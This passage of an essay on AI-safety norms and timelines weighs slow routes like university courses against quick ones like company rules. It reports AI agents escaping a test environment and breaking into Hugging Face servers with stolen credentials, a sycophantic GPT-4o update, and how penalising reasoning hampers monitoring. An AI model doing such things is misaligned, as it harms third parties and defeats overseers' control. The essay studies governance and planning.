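The episode is evidence both for and against the strength of the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect people who break a norm to justify themselves, and Pachocki did so in public. But OpenAI launched Astra that same week. OpenAI also didn't need to penalise the model's reasoning to make it harder to monitor, so a company could follow the norm's wording while defeating its purpose. Korbak and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, but advised only that developers consider whether to proceed with such a design and document the decision.

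Competition makes a stricter norm hard to keep. If a rival can build an equally capable model more cheaply by hiding more of the model's reasoning, a company that refuses to do the same has to spend more or fall behind. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted by Slashdot, suggested that laws might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom. That seems right if recurrent depth turns out to have large benefits. The norm against penalising written reasoning has survived partly because the penalties don't work very well, so companies give up little by avoiding them.

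### Safety reports and outside evaluators

Safety reports are a less flattering example of how quickly companies act, because managers had made the promises themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments. Less than a year later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release.

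Google published a model card soon afterwards, and one AI governance expert called it "meager". Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o.

By October 2026, Google was doing much more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and includes sections on independent outside testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. Length doesn't prove that a report is candid, but a short model card would probably leave out results like those of the accidental penalty.

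The improvement took up to 29 months after the promise in Seoul. Researchers' expectations and criticism in the press probably contributed, but the EU's code of practice arrived during the same period, so it's impossible to credit the norm alone. For someone with short timelines, it matters more that a written promise from management didn't guarantee a report on the company's best model ten months later.

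Outside evaluators can check whether a company's account of itself is accurate, if the company gives them access. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. About a year later, METR had gone from reviewing the company's argument to interviewing its staff, for an estimate of how much AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic could still redact what METR published.

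An emergency can lead a company to bring in outside investigators even faster. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

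### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers who had started the position paper. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what information they had shared.

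The researchers denied wrongdoing in their open letter of 8 October. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

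Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the researchers broke its rules on sharing information. A company that lets evaluators see its secrets does need such rules, and a breach could be serious even if the researchers meant well.

The effect on other staff could be much the same either way. According to the letter, if people can now lose their jobs for conduct that was "considered normal last month", everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A researcher who isn't sure whether they can send an email to METR probably won't send it. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules for working with evaluators, which would also protect its secrets.

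So far, the only evidence that the dismissals have silenced people comes from the three researchers, who have an interest in the dispute. Some OpenAI employees had been willing to speak up before, and the letter says 394 of them signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures show that the petition had support among staff, but managers still decide whether to act on it.

Managers can also reorganise the people whose job is to uphold a norm. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The reorganisation alone doesn't show whether this will spread responsibility for safety through the company or leave nobody with enough authority to insist on it.

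### Norms written into the models

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. If an AI system runs an experiment and writes the report, the company's training partly determines whether the report mentions failed runs. Companies can influence this by writing documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

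A model doesn't simply read such a document and obey it. Anthropic described its original method in December 2022:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the written principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic uses these choices to train a second model that scores answers, and then uses the scores as rewards in further training.

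Anthropic now uses the constitution more widely. Claude helps write training material based on it, including conversations where the principles matter, and ranks possible replies.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a related method called deliberative alignment. A model first receives the relevant safety rules with each request and reasons about how they apply. OpenAI keeps the best examples and trains the model on them with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall the rules. Another model, which has the rules, then scores the trained model's answers. It isn't shown the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. So OpenAI was already applying the norm about written reasoning in its method for teaching models other norms, seven months before the position paper.

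Companies can revise the documents that describe how their models should behave much faster than universities can revise degrees. OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024 and five revised versions by the end of 2025, about one every four months. Anthropic published its constitution in May 2023 and replaced it with a far longer one in January 2026. If a revision takes four months and the company needs another three to eight to train and release a model on it, the total lag is roughly seven months to a year. The training and release time is an assumption, but even if it were doubled, the lag would be far below the five years or more that a new master's course would need.

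Few people write the documents that guide frontier models' behavior. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the work on Anthropic's 2026 constitution, with a handful of main co-authors and comments from others inside and outside the company. In 2025, OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how models should behave, and changed parts of its Model Spec as a result.

Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should put heavy weight on keeping its own work and the models it helps to build understandable to humans when it helps to develop AI. Korbak and colleagues wanted something similar from developers. A human team might take years to pick up such a habit as members come and go, whereas every copy of a new model starts with the same training.

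The same training can also give every copy the same fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it within days. Its Model Spec already said that models shouldn't be sycophantic. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the effect of other rewards that kept flattery in check. The new reward influenced the model's behavior more than the written norm did.

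The Hugging Face break-in is more alarming. It's hard to imagine any version of the Model Spec allowing an agent to use stolen credentials on another company's servers. The incident suggests that a model working hard on a task can ignore a rule that almost any human engineer would recognise. It doesn't show how often released models break the rules, because agents in a testing environment may not have had all the training that released models get.

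The documents themselves can be unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as being helpful and respecting a business's interests. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other, they were much more likely to break the Model Spec. The AI systems that judged compliance often disagreed about the same answer, so more training on the same text wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem.

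How much these documents matter for research also depends on how much of that research AI does. Google's October report found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. The habits of human researchers therefore still matter a lot, at least at Google.

Someone who wants AI research to include honest reports of failed experiments could therefore try to persuade the few people who write these documents to add that norm and test whether models follow it. The company could give a model a research task in which some runs fail, and check whether its report mentions them. The company would have to keep the model's private reasoning out of the scoring, or it might teach the model to hide the failures better.

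## How much is slow influence worth when the date is uncertain?

A course that needs twelve years to change how companies build AI is still worth something, because AI might take longer than that to transform the world. The probability that it does is the survival probability, S(L), where L is the lag in years. If the course does all its good when it's in time and none when it's late, then:

expected value = S(L) × value if in time

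In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, but he now thinks he gave that worry too much weight.

The formula is slightly too harsh on slow plans, because a norm that arrives late can still be worth something.

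### How much each forecast leaves

Forecasters disagree widely about S(L). In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the American presidential term that ends in January 2029. He gave 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. He has since moved his forecast to earlier dates. Someone who replied to the Forethought essay gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

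| Forecast | Milestone | Chance that it comes later than this |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 1 year: 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 3 years: 72%; 7 years: 37%; 11 years: 24% |
| Reply to Ord's essay | Fully automated AI research | 2.5 years: 75%; 5 years: 50% |
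| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 3 years: 90%; 5 years: 80%; 12 years: 50% |
| Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, April–May 2026 | AGI | 13 years: 80%; 24 years: 60% |

The last row uses the experts' overall chances of AGI, about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The years run from the date of each forecast, so about nine months of Ord's have already passed. The milestones also differ. The survey's 80% is much too generous for norms about AI research, because the deadline for changing them could come long before AGI.

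These numbers also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group shortened its forecasts again in November. The forecasts could easily change a lot while a university is approving a course.

### When a norm spreads gradually

A single lag suits a book better than a norm, because a norm gains followers over many years. A better measure adds up how far the norm would have spread by each possible arrival date:

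expected adoption = Σ P(t) × A(t)

P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t, and A(t) is the share of senior practitioners who hold the norm by then.

Suppose a new course has no effect for seven years, after which its graduates hold 10% of senior posts until year eleven and 25% from then on. These shares are invented, but the timing is in line with the faster master's routes. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chance of arrival is 13% between years seven and eleven and 24% later, so expected adoption is 0.13 × 10 + 0.24 × 25, or about 7%. Ord's forecast gives about 15%, if his probabilities are spread evenly between the years he names.

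The sum avoids the easy mistake of assuming that a long plan has no effect until it is finished. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined founding a local AI safety group. It takes two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand them. The group then runs for five years, its members need five years to become capable researchers, and they do five years of research, for a total of nineteen years. But somebody who joined at the end of year four could be doing research by year nine, so treating the whole project as a nineteen-year bet undervalues it.

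However, a norm's value may not grow in proportion to its adoption. If a quarter of a group must adopt a norm before everyone else follows, as in the naming game, reaching 10% may achieve very little. The date when the norm passes the threshold then matters most, and the simple S(L) is close to the right measure after all.

### How much better a slow plan has to be

Suppose someone can choose between a plan that takes three years, such as one of the faster fellowships, and a course that takes twelve. On Ord's forecast, the plan has a 90% chance of being in time and the course has a 50% chance. The course is the better choice only if, when it's in time, it does more than 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much good for the same effort.

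The required multiple grows as more of the probability falls in the next few years. The last two rows below use an invented forecast with 70% of the probability before 2030 and 90% before 2039. Under that forecast, a plan that takes a few months also has a 90% chance of being in time.

| Forecast | Quick plan | Slow plan | How many times better the slow plan must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the survey | Immediate | 13 years | 1.25 |
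| Ord | 3 years | 12 years | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | 3 years | 11 years | 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Immediate | 1 year | 1.5–2.9 |
| Invented, 70% before 2030 | 3 years | 12 years | 3 |
| Invented, 70% before 2030 | A few months | 12 years | 9 |

On the invented forecast, the twelve-year plan is worth far less than one that takes a few months, but still a third as much as the three-year plan, because the three-year plan would usually be late too. Someone with very short timelines therefore has little reason to move from degrees to fellowships and stop there. Most of the gain comes from finding something that works within months, such as changing a company's own rules.

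The multiple compares what the plans achieve on average when they're in time, so those averages must account for everything else that can go wrong. If only a third of a course's influence lasts through graduation, job-hunting and promotion, and the three-year plan has no such losses, the course must start out 5.4 times as good to break even on Ord's forecast.

Ord doesn't think multiples of this size rule out slow work, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His examples include founding a research field, finishing a PhD, rising through a large organisation and training promising students in AI safety.

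Ord has some impressive examples of slow influence. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field he called "AI governance", and Ord didn't understand what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close.

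These are all successes, and a fair estimate would include the organisations and books that failed. But they do show that worrying about a deadline can lead people to abandon worthwhile projects. If Ord had trusted the shorter forecasts of the time, he would have given up a project that had time to work.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines which kinds of work are worth more early on and which are worth more later. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, meaning that people can see what is needed more clearly when they are closer to the danger. Someone who spends a decade on a safety problem may discover that it was the wrong problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway.

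Other work gains from an early start. Changing a field's direction matters more before it has gone far the wrong way, and a skill is more useful to someone who has longer to use it. Early recruits can also bring in more recruits. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

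Ord therefore recommended a decade of building up the field, followed by more direct research. That decade ended in 2024. When he wrote, experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, whereas his median for transformative AI is now about twelve years. His argument still holds, but much more of the work should now be the direct research he recommended for later.

It is hard to foresee which norms will be useful years from now, just as it is with research. A student who learns never to penalise a model's written reasoning has learned a norm that is valuable for today's models, but in 2038 models may not reason in writing at all. Reporting failed experiments will probably still matter for as long as people run experiments. In the Forethought essay, Ord similarly argues that because there were no large language models nine years ago, anyone planning for 2035 should be less keen on approaches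 that depend on the details of today's world. A course that will take years to have an effect should therefore teach the more general norms and leave the specific ones to the companies.

Ord's 2014 essay also mentions serial depth, meaning work whose stages have to be finished in order, as when builders finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before starting the tenth. Changing norms through students is an extreme case, because extra money can pay for more places on a course but can't do much to shorten the time it takes to earn a degree or a promotion. Anyone who wants this route to work by 2038 has to start soon.

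### Growth against neglect

On Ord's forecast, a twelve-year plan has to be 1.8 times as good as a three-year one to make up for the risk of being late, which requires growth of about 7% a year over the extra nine years. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, a slower plan needs a threefold gain over eight years, or growth of about 15% a year.

Those rates aren't absurd. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives 10–25% a year for the past growth of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the early funding for AI safety. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that the movement's funding grew even faster, by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. But one of the main funders it named was the FTX Foundation, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after the period the estimate covers.

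It's also doubtful that courses grow like this. A compulsory class of 200 produces 200 graduates every year, and the calculation for gradual adoption already counts that accumulation. A course's influence compounds only if its graduates teach the norm to others or other universities copy the course. Student groups and mentored fellowships seem more likely to grow this way than a required lecture course, at least until they run out of interested people or mentors.

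Few people work on these problems today, which weakens the case for growth. Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* why this favours preparing for AI to arrive early. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra researcher-year is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 in total as on one that will receive 1,000. If AI comes early, people will have had less time to work on these problems, so each person's contribution counts for more.

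He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using two models. The first counts only the direct effect of the work:

value of early work / value of late work = relative probability × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work on late problem / total work on early problem)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was much less likely.

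The second model assumes that work now attracts more work later, at a steady rate of growth. What matters then is how much people have already done on each problem:

value of early work / value of late work = relative probability × (past work on late problem / past work on early problem)

The median estimates were 0.22 and 3, whose product is 0.66. Based on growth alone, work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable.

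Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. The inputs were very uncertain, since most were based on only five estimates. The researchers' answers for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and changing that number alone moves the first result from about 0.5 to 10. Since 2015, forecasters have come to consider early arrival far more likely. If the other estimates are unchanged, the growth model favours early scenarios once they are more than a third as likely as late ones. Those estimates are eleven years old, but the change in forecasts is large enough to weaken the growth argument considerably.

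### Are the early scenarios more worth influencing?

S(L) treats every arrival date as equally important. The person who replied to the Forethought essay with the five-year median thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because those worlds are more dangerous and so offer more chance to help, and partly because they look more like the present and are easier to plan for.

Under Ord's forecast, the three-year plan is in time for 40 percentage points of early arrivals (within twelve years) and 50 of late ones. If influencing a world where AI arrives early is twice as valuable as influencing one where it arrives late, the plan scores 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. The twelve-year plan still scores 0.5, so the required multiple rises from 1.8 to 2.6. If the late worlds are twice as valuable instead, it falls to 1.4.

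Forethought's researchers aren't convinced that scenarios with early automation deserve extra weight. They agree that an AI takeover is more likely if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and they think it would go better on a 2035 timeline. Two of them estimated that, without a takeover, the future would then be worth 30–50% more than on a 2027 timeline. They argue that faster progress makes it more likely that a few people seize power, while much longer timelines give authoritarian governments more influence.

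A person who could cut the takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on the 2027 timeline only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. The researchers admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured short timelines. It's probably wiser to treat the estimate as a warning against assuming that short timelines matter more, rather than as a reason to favour 2035.

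They conclude, more practically, that the answer depends on what someone has to offer. Experienced people who can start working on takeover risk now should focus on the near end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders should focus on the far end, because money is hard to spend well quickly. Work to improve the future in other ways probably has the most influence if AI is more than ten years away. Outreach to college students seems to them much less valuable on a 2027 timeline than on a 2035 or 2045 one.

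Most research norms are meant to prevent loss of control, so they belong with work on takeover risk. A course whose graduates fill a quarter of senior posts only after ten to twenty years would miss most of the period when that work matters most. It might also reach the wrong people, since careful American graduates would be less useful if the most important systems were built elsewhere. Forethought's researchers expect China and the United States to be about equally likely to lead if automation takes until 2045, and expect the AI safety community to lose much of its current access to the leading projects.

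### If someone slows AI down

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their dates, but they call for an industry-wide pause or a slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Anyone who uses their dates to judge a slow plan should therefore account for the chance that such a slowdown happens, which would give the plan more time.

Suppose a forecaster gives a twelve-year plan a 10% chance of being in time if nobody slows AI down, and a 60% chance if somebody does. If a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, the plan's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%, twice its chance without a slowdown. If a slowdown would also raise a three-year plan's chance from 30% to 90%, that plan's overall chance becomes 42%. To be worth as much as the three-year plan, the twelve-year plan would then have to achieve about 2 times as much when it is in time, rather than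 3 times as much.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest chance of delay can provide more than half of a slow plan's remaining value. If a delay is achievable, people working on it would raise the value of every course and fellowship already under way, without having to run any themselves. Another person who replied to Ord thinks the AI safety community does too little to lengthen timelines and too much research that would need long timelines to be useful.

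A norm of finishing safety tests before a release could itself lengthen timelines a little, because a company whose senior staff insist on it will sometimes release later. But one company's delay wouldn't change the world's timeline much if its competitors kept to their own schedules.

### What should student groups do?

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers* tells student organisers to favour people who could be useful within two or three years, but it still recommends that every group have a succession plan, with written records and a leader in training. New students arrive each year, timelines may be longer than expected, and handing over a working group is much easier than restarting one that has shut down.

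The advice to keep a group going seems good under almost any forecast, because it takes few resources and preserves the chance to do slow work later without committing many people to it now.

The preference for graduate students is more debatable. One commenter on the guide argued that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year period, because people with little experience have produced some of the best work in AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a grantmaker, reports that less than a year has often passed between someone getting involved and doing useful work, even among university students. It treats timelines as a worry mainly for outreach to schools. In the funder's 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 25% named a university group among the four main influences on their careers.

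That survey doesn't show how many other students joined a group and then did something else. The results from Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group that placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in the 2025–26 academic year and called it an outlier, don't show this either. Still, both suggest that student groups can produce useful people fairly quickly, even if few of them will soon run a training team.

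An organiser at the University of Chicago defended working with beginners on different grounds. A first research project can bring a student about a year closer to a job in AI safety, but the whole path still takes at least three years, which is too slow for the timeline in *AI 2027*. The organiser still thinks the work makes sense, because university groups have much more influence if AI takes five years or longer. The students who took short timelines most seriously tended to leave, and three had dropped out, so the group was mostly advising people who planned to stay.

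The organiser admitted to being biased, because they give short timelines a lower probability than most organisers do. But the argument for speeding up beginners' progress doesn't depend entirely on that view. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the shorter of the two considered here, the chance of being in time falls by about nine percentage points a year between 2029 and 2033, so saving a student one year in that period raises the chance by about nine points. On Ord's forecast, it raises the chance by about five.

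The time a group takes from its organisers may matter more than who it recruits. One former organiser regretted much of the time spent starting a college club, because direct work had turned out to have far more impact. The guide likewise tells people who already do important research not to give it up to run a group.

Efforts to persuade established researchers could start later than undergraduate recruitment and still matter. In the comments on Leong's essay, one person expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all" if AGI was five years away, but said this didn't apply to efforts to reach executives, policymakers and existing researchers. Another thought that persuading people at graduate level and above could still matter in the last five years, "although probably earlier is better for norm changes". This is consistent with how quickly norms can take effect inside companies.

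### One person's choice and a whole field's

A field can prepare for several arrival dates at once by having different people work on each. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends spreading resources across periods because the right work depends on when the danger comes.

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns gives a rough way to divide effort between quick and slow work. If quick work helps only when AI comes early, slow work helps only when AI comes late, and success matters equally in both cases, the best share of effort for slow work equals the probability that AI comes late. That share is 24% under Kokotajlo's March forecast for plans that need eleven years, or 240 people in a field of 1,000, and 50% under Ord's forecast for plans that need twelve.

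In practice the slow share should be smaller, because quick work often keeps some of its value if AI comes late. A company that starts reporting its failures in 2027 may still be doing so in 2038. The person with the five-year median thinks work for short timelines transfers to long ones better than work for long timelines transfers to short ones. But the right share is unlikely to be zero, even for people who expect AI very soon.

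Ord suspects that the AI safety community is now betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he concedes that nobody knows the full range of its work. He may be right about research culture, since Transformer reports that the time it takes to write papers discourages safety researchers whose timelines are shrinking. If they stop publishing and reviewing, they lose a way to influence the norms of researchers who continue.

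One person doesn't need to divide their time the way the field divides its effort. Someone deciding what to do next should ask what the field lacks and what they can do unusually well. A lecturer who already teaches machine learning can add a class on reporting failures this spring with a few days' work, but would need years to gain any authority at an AI company. An engineer who runs safety tests at one of those companies would have very little reason to leave to design a degree.

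Mowshowitz has a useful test for plans of either kind. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events to come after 2027, or if it fails without a fallback when they do come later. A lecturer might pass this test by teaching final-year PhD students first and keeping the same material for undergraduates. A campaign that tells everyone the world will change in 2027 would fail it, because people may stop listening if the world hasn't changed by 2028.

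People deciding whether to abandon a long project should also count only the years that remain. A student four years into a five-year PhD would save only one year by dropping out. Someone who ignores this could abandon one long project after another without finishing any, because forecasts can move by a year or more within a few months.
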